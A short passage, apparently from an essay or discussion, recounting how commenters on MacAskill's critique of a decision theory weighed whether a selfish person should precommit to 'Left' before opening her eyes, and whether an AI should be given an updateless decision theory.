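Readers of MacAskill's critique had reached the same point years earlier. One commenter observed that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Another agreed, but imagined her replying that she had made no such commitment and cared only about herself, not about any simulation of her, so it was rational to take Right. That commenter saw no need to build such selfishness into an AI, and so didn't object to giving one an updateless theory. But the commenter could find no reply to a human who does have selfish values, other than to show that those values are wrong.
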